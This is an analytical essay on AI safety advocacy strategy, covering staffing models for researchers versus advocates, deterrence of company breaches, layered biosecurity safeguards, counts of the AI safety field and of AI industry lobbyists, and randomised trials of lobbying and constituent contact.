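| 0.7 | 0.3 | 181 / 77 | −6.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 129 / 129 | +21.5% |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 86 / 172 | +50.7% |

If research and advocacy are weighted equally, hiring one more advocate raises impact by 0.9 percent, and hiring one more researcher raises it by 0.25 percent. Green-Lowe makes the same point without a formula, arguing that the 200th person to study AI risks has little leverage if only 60 advocates can use the results. But if research deserved a weight of about 0.78, the present ratio of researchers to advocates would already be the best.

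The table also assumes that people lose no effectiveness when they change jobs. An even split would turn about 73 researchers into advocates. If each were half as effective as an established advocate, the gain with equal weights would shrink from 21.5 percent to 2.8 percent. Moving only about 45 people would be better, with a gain of 4.5 percent. The loss of effectiveness therefore weakens the case for converting researchers much more than the case for hiring new advocates from outside the field.

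The formula multiplies the two kinds of work, so it predicts that a field without advocates has no impact. That is wrong for technical research, which companies can adopt on their own. The formula also treats every extra advocate as a gain. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, an essay that supports expansion, points out that failed research usually wastes only effort, while failed advocacy can make AI policy partisan or lock in flawed rules. If some recruits do harm, the figures in the table overstate the value of advocacy.

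Tracking what happens to a year's policy papers could give some evidence about the weights. Advocates would be the scarcer resource if many papers contained usable proposals that nobody had time to take to a legislator's office, while research would be scarcer if advocates kept hearing questions that no paper answered. The anecdotes conflict. Green-Lowe met offices that needed only a basic fact about whistleblower law, but Segerie found that a new study improved every presentation he gave.

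### Monitoring and penalties

How much a watchdog can achieve depends on what a breach costs the company. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats breaking a rule as an ordinary choice, which people make when they expect to gain more from it than from their alternatives. For a company that cares only about average profit, what matters is:

expected penalty = chance of being caught and punished × size of the penalty

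Suppose a law like California's SB 53 carried a fine of $1 million. If much better monitoring raised the chance of punishment from 5 to 20 percent, the expected penalty would rise from $50,000 to $200,000. A company that could earn an extra $10 million by skipping a safety test and releasing a model early would skip the test in either case. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed $200 million at a 5 percent chance of punishment, or $50 million at a 20 percent chance.

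Damage to the company's reputation can raise the expected penalty enough to deter a breach. Suppose exposure would also cost the company a $100 million contract. The expected penalty would then be about $5 million at the lower chance of exposure and $20 million at the higher one. A breach worth $10 million would be profitable only at the lower chance, so in this example the extra watchdogs would change what the company does.

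Becker's analysis also contains an argument against relying on monitors. Monitors cost money, whereas a legislature could get the same expected penalty of $200,000 by keeping the chance of punishment at 5 percent and raising the fine to $4 million. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few very heavily. Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is extreme. He also cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the likelihood of conviction usually deterred people more than the severity of the sentence. Evidence about crimes like burglary is a doubtful guide to how AI companies behave, though. A safer inference is that fines and monitoring each increase the effect of the other. Each percentage point that a watchdog adds to the chance of punishment raises the expected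 penalty by $10,000 if the fine is $1 million and by $500,000 if it is $50 million.

A breach that a watchdog detects may still go unpunished. If a watchdog raises the share of breaches it detects from 10 to 40 percent and the regulator acts on half of them, the chance of punishment is 20 percent. If the regulator never acts, the fine deters nobody. *What Happens After the Alarm?* (Hall and Miler 2008) extends the subsidy idea to this problem. Legislators can press an agency to act by warning that it could face a damaging investigation if it does nothing, but they lack the time and gain little from it, so lobbyists do much of the work for them. A watchdog that gives a friendly legislator a well-documented case may therefore achieve more than one that publishes the same findings on its website.

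If this model is right, companies should comply better when monitoring increases, and they should improve most where they have the most to lose. An equal improvement everywhere would suggest that the breaches were honest mistakes that companies fixed once somebody pointed them out.

### Layers of defence

Some defence-oriented work blocks harm directly. Suppose three safeguards stand between an attacker and a biological weapon: a chatbot that refuses to help, a DNA supplier that screens orders, and a health agency that watches for unusual infections. If each misses 30 percent of attempts and they fail independently, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent, of attempts get past all three. The second safeguard cuts the share of attempts that get through by 21 percentage points, the third cuts it by 6.3, and a fourth would cut it by 1.9.

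That result depends mostly on the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. All three might rely on the same list of known pathogens, which would not include a newly designed virus. If a shared weakness like this defeats every layer in 10 percent of cases, and the layers behave as before in the rest, the overall failure rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.027, or about 12.4 percent. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the rate to 10.7 percent, and adding more could never bring it below 10 percent. Keeping three layers but halving how often the shared weakness defeats them would lower it to 7.6 percent. So the next person to join might do more good by improving the list than by building another screen.

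*When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) warns that layered defenses help less against intelligent attackers, who can probe each layer and aim at its weakest point. No amount of consumer antivirus software will stop a government's hackers, and one very secure system may be better than several mediocre ones. For AI systems far more capable than people, OscarD would likewise prefer a single strong, checkable argument that the system is safe to a collection of weaker ones. But such arguments are hard to find, and even a good one may contain an unnoticed mistake.

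The number of people available also matters. Working on several layers can use many kinds of skill, from microbiology to public communication, which suits a growing field. But if there is only one full-time researcher, OscarD suggests it may be better to put all their effort into one layer, since spending half a day a week on each of several could leave them all unfinished.

Testers could measure how independent the layers are by running the same simulated attacks against all of them. If the attacks that get past the chatbot are no more likely than others to pass the DNA screen, extra layers will add roughly what simple multiplication implies. If the same few attacks get through every layer, the field needs people who can find out what those attacks have in common.

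## How many people do this work and how fast their number has grown

How much another advocate adds depends partly on how many people already do the work and how many work against them. Nobody keeps a register of people in AI safety, so most available figures are one person's count from websites, LinkedIn profiles or lobbying records. These counts are good enough to show a tenfold difference in size between groups, but a 50 percent difference could easily be an error.

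### A count of the whole field

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) has the fullest count. He estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 he had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn presence and publications. If only some of the staff worked on AI safety, he guessed what fraction did. He describes each final figure as "an intuitive guess".

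Two sets of totals are in circulation because he corrected the post after publishing it. The first version had 645 technical FTEs, 620 of them at groups that were still active, and 489 non-technical FTEs at 45 organisations. A reader then noticed that one research group, Apart Research, appeared twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. McAleese replaced the two entries with a single one of 30, and the technical total became 629, with 604 at active groups. (The original rows add up to 649, so the first total also contained a small slip in addition.) The non-technical total rose to 500 FTEs at 49 organisations, but the table printed under the post still has the original 45. Grouped by the role that McAleese gave each organisation, that table looks like this:

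| Role | Organisations | FTEs | Share of FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 16 | 223 | 46% |
| Research | 17 | 161 | 33% |
| Advocacy | 9 | 79 | 16% |
| Forecasting | 1 | 20 | 4% |
| Whistleblower support | 1 | 5 | 1% |
| Watchdog | 1 | 1 | 0.2% |

The largest advocacy groups were PauseAI, with 20 full-time equivalents (FTEs), and The Future Society, with 18. ControlAI, which briefs legislators on the risk of extinction from AI, and the Future of Life Institute had 10 each. The only watchdog was AI Lab Watch, with one FTE.

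These labels are crude because each organisation gets only one. Encode AI, which lobbies and files court briefs, is counted under governance with 7 FTEs, and SaferAI, which scores companies' risk management, is counted under research with 14. Moving both would raise the total for advocacy, watchdog and whistleblower groups from 85 to 106 FTEs, or 22 percent of the 489 in the non-technical field. Several groups are missing, including the Midas Project, the Secure AI Project, Stop AI and LASST. Adding them would hardly change the field's total, but it could easily double or triple the number of people doing watchdog work.

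The governance row also includes people who work for governments rather than try to influence them. McAleese assigns 50 FTEs to the European AI Office, 25 to the UK's AI Security Institute and 10 to its American counterpart. In the table, these three offices have more staff than all nine advocacy groups combined.

### Three growth rates

Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years is about 40 percent a year. But McAleese also fitted curves to his data for 2010 to 2025, and the curve for technical FTEs rises by only 21 percent a year. He reports about 30 percent for non-technical FTEs, although he fitted a straight line, which adds the same number of people each year and so has no constant percentage rate.

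Part of the gap comes from combining two groups that grew at different speeds. On his headline figures, technical staff doubled (26 percent a year) and non-technical staff grew fivefold (71 percent a year). The rest of the gap comes from two features of the data that push the estimates in opposite directions.

First, the 2025 list covers more organisations than the 2022 list did. If McAleese overlooked a group in 2022 and found it in 2025, its whole staff appears as growth. The 25 non-technical organisations in the table that were founded in 2022 or earlier had 294 FTEs in 2025. Either they had roughly tripled in size since his estimate of 100, or that estimate missed many of them.

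Second, the fitted curves assume that every organisation has had its present staff since it was founded. For instance, they include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from 2010 onwards. This inflates the early headcounts and makes growth look slower than it was. McAleese's model gives about 50 people in technical AI safety in 2015. A reader who remembered that year guessed 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that the model's figure was too high.

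Under the same assumption for the non-technical table, that the 25 older organisations already had their 2025 staff in 2022, the non-technical field grew from 294 to 489, or about 18 percent a year, compared with 71 percent in the headline figures. The true rate is probably in between, and the data don't narrow it down much further.

The same calculation for advocacy groups alone gives 33 FTEs in 2022 and 79 in 2025, an increase of about 34 percent a year. Advocacy seems to have grown faster than the rest of the non-technical field, from a very low base. New organisations account for 46 of the 79 FTEs, including PauseAI and ControlAI, both founded in 2023. They also include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which already existed. McAleese lists it as a technical research group of 10 that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy group of 5 that opened the same year, so part of the growth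 in advocacy came from people who switched from technical research.

Government offices account for much of the remaining growth. Of the 195 non-technical FTEs at organisations founded after 2022, 85 are at the three government bodies. These bodies may matter a great deal for safety, and advocates may have helped bring them about, but they did not add to the number of advocates.

### What the count misses

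Most of the critical comments on McAleese's post said his numbers were too low. His table lists 10 FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, but a researcher there put the number at 18. The researcher also argued that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out academics who do the same work under another name. He added that many Chinese groups were missing. Another reader pointed out that Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations, all policy groups, were missing too.

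Another reader compared the old and new data and saw that McAleese had revised almost every past year upwards. If he keeps finding people who had been working on AI safety for years, there are presumably more he hasn't found. The reader extrapolated from past revisions to an undercount of 50 to 100 percent, which would mean a field of roughly 1,650 to 2,200 FTEs. McAleese replied that some of the revisions had come from his change of method, so that estimate of the undercount is probably too high.

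Some entries are too high. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 FTEs in the table, estimated that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very powerful AI. He expected similar overcounting at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. He also asked why McAleese had included Google DeepMind but not other frontier companies, and named Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. (OpenAI does appear in both tables, and Anthropic in the technical one.)

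Safety staff inside AI companies are especially hard to count. McAleese's technical table lists 90 across Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, but one reader thought he had undercounted DeepMind's team. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimates very roughly that everyone working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people at most. They can't do watchdog work as defined here, because they work inside the companies.

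Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026, but there are updates for single organisations. ControlAI, one of the better-known advocacy groups, had between 9 and 15 full-time staff during 2025 and early 2026, according to lgonza (2026), who wrote with a co-author for Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. They report that about three of these staff worked on the UK's parliaments, one on Canada's and slightly more than one on the US Congress.

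### Researchers and advocates in the United States

The staffing model above used Green-Lowe's count of 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates in American AI governance. The ratio Segerie quotes, 3.6 researchers per advocate, comes from the same count.

Green-Lowe sorted people by job title, counting a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "government relations associate" or "communications director" as an advocate. He split managers between the two groups according to what their staff did, and support staff in proportion to each institution's work. He left out government employees, most professors, technical researchers, and people who recruit or raise money for the field. Because he classified individuals, a lobbyist at a research institute counts as an advocate, whereas McAleese's method would count her as a researcher.

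Green-Lowe has not published the list because some organisations prefer not to be known publicly for work on catastrophic risk, and he thought a dispute about naming them would distract from his argument. Outsiders therefore can't easily check it, but he offered to show it to people with a specific concern about the method, and he says anyone could rebuild it from public sources in a few hours.

He is confident that the ratio lies between 3 and 4, and it stays in that range when his more debatable choices are changed. He excluded the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Counting them all as researchers would raise the ratio to 4.0. He also excluded the 10 staff of his own organisation, CAIP, because he expected it to close. Counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1.

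Job titles could be a bigger source of error, since a policy analyst who spends every Tuesday in congressional offices is counted entirely as a researcher. Green-Lowe tried to adjust for this and still found a ratio of researchers to advocates near three to one, but he was guessing that such people spend a tenth of their time on advocacy. If the average were a third, and their hours were as useful as a professional advocate's, the United States would have the equivalent of about 123 advocates and 135 researchers. Nobody appears to have surveyed how researchers divide their time, though a survey of a few dozen would settle the question.

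### Many trainees, few posts

Many people want to join the field. AI safety research fellowships, which train people for several weeks or months, should produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. The forecast rests partly on unpublished research, but even 2,000 graduates would be nearly twice McAleese's estimate of the size of the entire field. MATS, one of the most selective programmes, reports that 80 percent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety. Less prestigious programmes probably place a smaller share.

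Most of this training is for technical research. Around 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for governance and policy, with perhaps a few hundred graduates a year. One of the best known, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Britain, had a record 74 participants in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Even these programmes teach mostly policy research. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* says that there is still no training route for lobbyists and that the field has few posts for people who carry out plans rather than write them.

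Employers report a lack of experienced people, either those who have worked in politics and know how a committee or an agency operates, or those who understand both the technology and the policy process. A three-month fellowship can't provide much of that experience. Some policy fellowships have also taken fewer people than they had room for, which suggests that many applicants didn't meet the requirements. Public information on governance hiring is limited and partly dates from 2023, so this could be out of date.

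If it is right, persuading more graduates to apply would add little capacity for advocacy. Funding salaried posts would add more, particularly if they went to people leaving congressional offices or established campaigns, who would need less training.

### Who pays

Most of that money would have to come from a few donors. Coefficient Giving, the foundation previously called Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. It declines to fund some categories of project because of constraints on its public position, and groups in those categories have few other funders to approach. Julian Hazell, who used to make grants there, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants and that together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He says they are so short of time that they miss good opportunities.

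This arrangement makes it hard to judge a group's work by whether the group survives. A group may close because its work was poor, or because one foundation had no staff member free to assess it. Some people in the field also object that AI policy grantmakers have little experience of advocacy. One of those grantmakers has answered that experience helps less than people think, because advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked. That may well be true, but it implies that grantmakers have little evidence about what an additional advocate achieves.

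CAIP closed in 2025 after running out of money. Most of the field's institutional donors had turned it down, according to Green-Lowe. Segerie, who runs a similar organisation, writes that CAIP's strategy looked sound to him and that he doesn't know why nobody funded it. The donors may have had good reasons that they didn't make public. If all 10 staff were advocates by Green-Lowe's definition and none found similar work, the United States lost about 15 percent of its AI governance advocates.

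### The other side in Washington

In the contest model, an advocate's influence depends on how many people are lobbying against her. The United States has fairly good data on lobbyists because federal law requires them to register. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched five years of federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found 1,332 lobbyists working on these issues in 2022 and 3,570 in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The number of clients hiring them rose from 304 to 1,024.

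Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade associations accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings in 2025, or 82 percent. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients made up the remaining 1,094.

The 3,570 lobbyists also work on many other subjects, as Tanglis and O'Grady point out, so the ratio of 64 lobbyists to each of Green-Lowe's 55.75 advocates overstates how outnumbered safety groups are. If the lobbyists spend a tenth of their time on AI, they amount to 357 full-time lobbyists, or about six for each advocate. If they spend a fifth, the ratio is about 13 to one.

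Many of them also don't oppose AI safety. Software and services companies had 1,448 of the corporate pairings, while most of the others belonged to organizations such as hospitals, banks, retailers, film companies and arms manufacturers. A hospital association that wants Medicare to pay for AI diagnosis, for example, is not opposing a law on testing for bioweapons. However, a keyword search misses lobbying that companies describe in vaguer terms, such as "energy infrastructure".

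The companies with the most at stake in frontier AI have large lobbying teams of their own. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists employed by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026. Their spending is still rising, and in the first half of 2026 OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). In the next three months OpenAI reported another $1.53 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and Nvidia $2.15 million.

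Those last three figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog, announced a total of $7.5 million for the same companies and months. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to Nvidia reporting under a tax-code definition of lobbying while the other two report under the lobbying law. The figures also don't show which side a company took. Anthropic's filing covers export controls, children's online safety and household electricity bills, and the totals count spending on these the same as spending to fight a safety law.

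Estimates for the whole industry have a similar problem. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. Oprysko's *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (2026) gives more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million in early 2025, which is more than the fourth-quarter record. The two figures must cover different things, so comparing them doesn't show that spending jumped by 40 percent within a few months. Within each series, growth was between 36 and 38 percent a year.

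The number of AI lobbyists grew 39 percent a year between 2022 and 2025, close to the 34 percent for advocacy groups in McAleese's table. This suggests that advocates roughly kept pace with the lobbyists but did not gain on them, though the comparison is loose because one figure is worldwide and the other American. If the ratio between the sides determines who wins, as in Tullock's formula, the advocacy field's fast growth may not have improved its odds.

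The growth in safety advocacy may have provoked some of the growth in AI lobbying, but most of the lobbyists would probably have arrived without it. The number of AI lobbyists was flat until 2022 and rose by two thirds in 2023, when ChatGPT had just made AI a concern for every industry. The newer clients came to Washington over data centres and copyright as well as safety. The size of the opposition therefore seems to depend mainly on things other than the number of advocates, which is mildly good news for anyone thinking of expanding the field.

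### London and Brussels

Britain publishes lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. lgonza and the co-author used these lists to count 530 meetings about AI between October 2024 and December 2025, of which 314 were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That department's meetings had 8.7 participants from industry for each one from elsewhere. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 for all non-industry participants combined. ControlAI had none at the department and about one across the government.

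Both writers belong to a group with close ties to ControlAI and did the count themselves, so someone else should repeat it. The count also makes ControlAI look more excluded than it was, because the disclosures leave out meetings with ordinary members of Parliament, the politicians ControlAI concentrates on. ControlAI had more than 160 meetings with politicians in the period the writers studied.

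The imbalance was similar in Brussels, where industry had 84 of the 97 European Commission meetings that Corporate Europe Observatory counted for 2023. Google alone had 10, nearly as many as all civil-society groups together. In all three capitals, companies had about five to nine times the presence of everyone else. The others include trade unions, universities and charities that may never mention catastrophic risk, so AI safety groups had only part of the smaller share.

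### The climate movement

Segerie compares AI safety with climate campaigning to show how small the AI safety field is. By late 2025 the UN's climate convention had admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers, and Climate Action Network, an international coalition, had more than 2,500 member groups in over 150 countries. McAleese's table lists 45 non-technical AI safety organisations, so the difference is close to a factor of a hundred.

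Those two climate figures overlap, and the first includes universities and business associations as well as campaigners. The climate movement has also had decades to grow. A fairer comparison would be with the number of climate groups a few years after the public first took an interest, but nobody has offered a count.

Comparisons of jobs are less useful. A reader of McAleese's post cited 690,900 full-time green jobs in the UK in 2023, but that figure includes people who install solar panels. McAleese preferred comparisons with large technical projects. He said the Human Genome Project took about 3,000 researchers, a figure he got from an AI model, and argued that a few thousand talented people can solve a major problem. That may hold for research, but the genome project did not have to win votes, so it is a poor guide to how many advocates a campaign needs.

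The gap looks smaller when individual campaigns are compared. Friends of the Earth had between 120 and 150 staff during the Big Ask, its campaign for a British climate law that began in 2005, and lgonza and the co-author estimate that 10 to 20 of them worked on Parliament. That is three to seven times the size of ControlAI's equivalent team, which has about three people. But Friends of the Earth led a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs in support of its campaign, while ControlAI's British supporters had sent a little over 10,000 emails by May 2026.

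## Randomised trials of lobbying, persuasion and monitoring

In a randomised trial, a lottery decides which legislators, voters or factories get a phone call, a visit or an inspection. The lottery prevents anyone from picking those who were already sympathetic or about to change, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the treatment.

Advocates rarely choose their targets at random, since they have good reason to approach the people most likely to help. But a few campaigns have let researchers randomise whom they contacted. The results give some evidence on whether contacting lawmakers has any effect, and a little on whether more contact has a larger effect.

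### Messages from constituents

Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, ran a randomised trial with a New Hampshire coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. The coalition's supporters wrote emails, which software sent to legislators Bergan had chosen at random. Bergan (2023), in *Ask the expert*, estimates that the emails raised support on critical votes by 20 percentage points. Porter Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, a review by the head of an American education campaign group, reports that the trial covered 120 legislators and two pivotal votes. The campaign was tiny, with an average of three emails per legislator according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on whether such campaigns are worth the effort.

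Twenty points is a large effect for three emails, and the sample was too small to measure it precisely. If half the 120 legislators got emails and about half the chamber supported the bill, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 2 to 38 points. Published estimates from small trials also tend to be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish statistically significant results. Here, only an estimate above 18 points would have been significant.

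The second trial found a smaller effect. For *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) worked with a coalition supporting a Michigan bill to require anti-bullying policies in public schools. They randomly assigned all 148 state legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls from constituents over two weeks. A consulting firm phoned constituents, told them about a teenager who had killed himself after older students assaulted him, and offered to connect them to their legislator immediately. Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

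The Michigan trial also varied the amount of contact, so it is unusually relevant to the claim that more advocates achieve more. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that the number of calls made no difference once a legislator had received any. Bergan suggests that a handful of calls may be enough because state legislators seldom hear from voters on minor issues.

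If that is right, the 23rd caller on the anti-bullying bill added nothing. But comparing the doses gives much weaker evidence than comparing some calls with none. Four equal groups would have had 37 legislators each, and two groups of that size can easily differ by 15 points by chance. *Writing Your Representatives* notes that the 65-call group showed a slightly weaker effect than the others, which could be chance too. The trial can't rule out a modest benefit from extra calls. It also didn't test the hundreds or thousands of calls that might make a legislator worry about re-election, which is how PauseAI hopes to win.

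Even if extra calls about one bill are useless, a larger field could assign people to other bills and legislators. The first few callers to each office would then account for most of the benefit, and new recruits would stop helping only once the field had covered every office that mattered.

Bergan expects weaker effects on publicised, polarising issues. The Michigan bill did have opponents, including some Republicans who saw it as a way to promote gay rights, but the parties had no settled positions on it. He and Cole checked whether ten characteristics of legislators, such as party and the closeness of the last election, changed the effect. Only being a Republican seemed to, and that result was no longer significant once they allowed for the number of tests. (Ten independent tests have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm.)

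Members of Congress receive far more messages than state legislators do. A New Hampshire representative has about 3,000 constituents, so three emails amount to one for every thousand constituents. Members of Congress were already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, according to a source that *Writing Your Representatives* cites, and an office that receives that many would probably not notice three more.

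The essay nevertheless uses the two trials to estimate how many messages it would take to change the result of a vote. The median estimates are 17,000 in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress, which would cost $440,000 and $58 million at the essay's assumed value for volunteers' time. The cost estimate for Congress ranges from $4 million to $500 million, and even that range may be too narrow. The model gives every message the same effect, although extra calls had no visible effect in Michigan. Sending 17,000 messages to 148 legislators would mean about 115 each, well above the largest number in the trial. The essay advises against applying the model to giant campaigns, and treats a campaign of 19,000 messages as having a 1 percent chance of changing a vote in Congress.

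### Briefings from lobbyists

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested a more professional kind of contact. Between 2016 and 2018 they ran four experiments in two state legislatures, one in the South and one in the Northeast. In each experiment, a lobbyist gave randomly chosen legislators information about pending proposals.

| Experiment | Legislators | Contact | Measure of support |
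|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | A disabled veteran discussed veterans' bills in person | Co-sponsoring the bill |
| 2 | 210 | A college's lobbyist emailed a research sheet twice | Tweeting support |
| 3 | 206 | The same lobbyist sent it by email and post | Tweeting support |
| 4 | 196 | The president of a college association sent an email | Tweeting support |

None of the four lobbyists' campaigns had a detectable effect. In the first three experiments, legislators briefed by the lobbyist were 1 to 3 points less supportive than the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. In the fourth, nobody in either group tweeted.

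Most legislators apparently received the message. The veteran met 22 of the 24 members assigned to him, and some offices answered the college lobbyist's emails. Many of the same legislators took part in Experiments 2 and 3, so Camp and colleagues could also check whether a second briefing helped. Legislators supported the proposals 2.4 percent of the time after no briefing, 3.2 percent after one and 1.2 percent after two. These figures depend on very few people. About 180 legislators served in both years, and each could support two programmes. If a quarter of those 360 cases had no briefing and a quarter had two, 2.4 percent would be about two tweets and 1.2 percent about one. The result is therefore only weak evidence against Segerie's belief that policymakers need to hear a message several times.

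In another arm of Experiment 1, a nonpartisan employee of the legislature gave the same briefing to other members. Those members were over 10 points more likely to co-sponsor than members who got no briefing. Part of that gap arose because two popular bills happened to be assigned to the employee's group, and the estimate fell to 4 points after Camp and colleagues adjusted for this. In an earlier trial with the same employee, the estimate was about 5 points.

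Camp and colleagues infer that legislators trust their own staff more than outside advocates. This is plausible, and if it holds elsewhere, placing a well-informed adviser inside a legislature would do more than hiring another lobbyist. But the trial had only one employee and one advocate. The lottery made the two groups of legislators comparable, but it couldn't rule out that the employee was simply better at explaining bills.

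### Why voters' messages worked and briefings didn't

The simplest explanation is that the messages carried different information. Legislators learn from a constituent's call that some voters care about a bill, and from a lobbyist's research sheet what the bill does. Camp and colleagues describe a trial by Alan Yan in which calls from an interest group's staff had no effect on state legislators, but there was some evidence that constituents' calls had one. Legislators in New Mexico also responded to information about voters. In 2008, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people there about the governor's spending plans and sent district results to a random half of the legislature. *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?* found that the members who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted.

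That finding gives AI safety groups a reason to commission polls of individual districts, since a member who sees only a national poll can assume that their own voters disagree with it. A district poll could also hurt the cause, because the New Mexico results moved legislators towards their constituents' view, whatever it was.

The lobbyists also faced a harder test than the callers, because the trials measured different kinds of support. A member has to vote one way or the other on the final bill, and remembering a few calls may be enough to sway one who is undecided. Legislators don't have to tweet about student aid, so a briefing could leave one somewhat more favourable without producing a tweet.

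In Experiments 2 and 3, the lobbyist asked every legislator for a tweet, including those in the comparison group. The lottery decided only who also received a one-page research sheet. These experiments therefore measured the added effect of the sheet and could not detect any effect of the request itself. Experiment 4 fixed this because the lobbyist did not contact the comparison group. But dozens of colleges were lobbying legislators for the same student-aid programme at the time, so one more email about it may have had very little effect.

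Timing and personal contact may matter as well. All four lobbyists' campaigns came after most of the drafting was over. Camp and colleagues accept that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when they can shape the agenda or get a clause into a bill. They also describe a trial by Christian Grose and others in which lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking their staff to dinner, but not by meeting them in the capitol. *Writing Your Representatives* adds that, according to conventional wisdom, lobbying works mainly through long-term relationships, which one or two extra contacts can't reproduce. (The lobbyists in these trials did already know many of the legislators, though.)

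The null results fit Hall and Deardorff's theory quite well. If lobbyists succeed mainly by doing useful work for legislators who already agree with them, a briefing for randomly chosen members should change few positions. The results are less encouraging for Segerie's plan to win over policymakers who haven't thought about the subject. ControlAI's briefings on extinction risk resemble the lobbyists' contacts more than the voters' messages, although they can begin long before a bill is finished.

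Chance could explain part of the difference too. Two encouraging trials, each covering one bill in one state, are not much evidence that messages from voters generally work, and three lobbyists are a small sample of the profession.

### Getting into the room

Kalla and Broockman tested whether donors get better access to congressional offices. They worked with a campaign group that emailed 191 offices to ask for meetings. The emails described the attendees as either local constituents or local campaign donors, chosen at random for each office. Senior officials made themselves available to the donors three to four times as often as to the constituents. The donors weren't famous or especially rich, so Kalla and Broockman suspected that large contributors get even better access.

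This makes the shortage of money in AI safety advocacy look more serious than Hall and Deardorff's theory implies, since they expected useful groups to get meetings without contributing to campaigns. But the trial did not measure whether the donors changed anyone's mind in their meetings.

What a constituent writes can affect whether a politician takes it seriously. Bergan and two colleagues showed local officials an email from an imaginary voter about the minimum wage. Officials who disagreed with the email were less inclined to believe that the writer understood the issue, was sincere or had even written the email. Citing a study raised officials' opinion of the writer's understanding more than claiming to have read a lot about the subject did. However, the trial measured opinions of an imaginary person, and officials who respect a writer may still vote the other way.

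### Persuading the public

If politicians respond to voters, changing voters' minds ought to be valuable, but it is difficult. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, mail and advertising. Their best estimate of the effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They did find effects in primaries and referendum campaigns, where party labels don't decide most people's votes. An AI law may be more like a referendum than a presidential race, at least until the parties take firm sides.

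The same two researchers got better results from deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens without judging and both people share relevant experiences. In their Miami trial of 501 voters, published in 2016, conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Three later experiments, published in 2020, involved 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in several parts of the United States. Exchanging stories reduced hostility to groups such as unauthorised immigrants by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. An effect of that size would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

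An effect of this size can matter in a close vote, but every conversation needs a trained person, so a campaign's results grow roughly in line with its staff. Most people can compare a memory of being treated unfairly with someone else's, but few have any experience that resembles losing control of a machine, so it's unclear whether the method would carry over to AI.

Campaigns also need supporters to act, and a message that persuades people can make them less willing to do so. Porter Magee describes two experiments by Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline, who emailed a total of 101,451 people on behalf of a climate group. A paragraph about the threat to the food supply made recipients' views more favourable to environmental action, but 15 percent fewer signed a petition than in the comparison group. A paragraph about the threat to their own health had a similar effect, with 13 percent fewer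 signing. Levine and Kline think people who feel threatened become less generous with their time and money. AI safety groups that lead with the prospect of extinction run a similar risk, and they would need to count signatures and phone calls as well as survey answers to find out whether their message discourages action.

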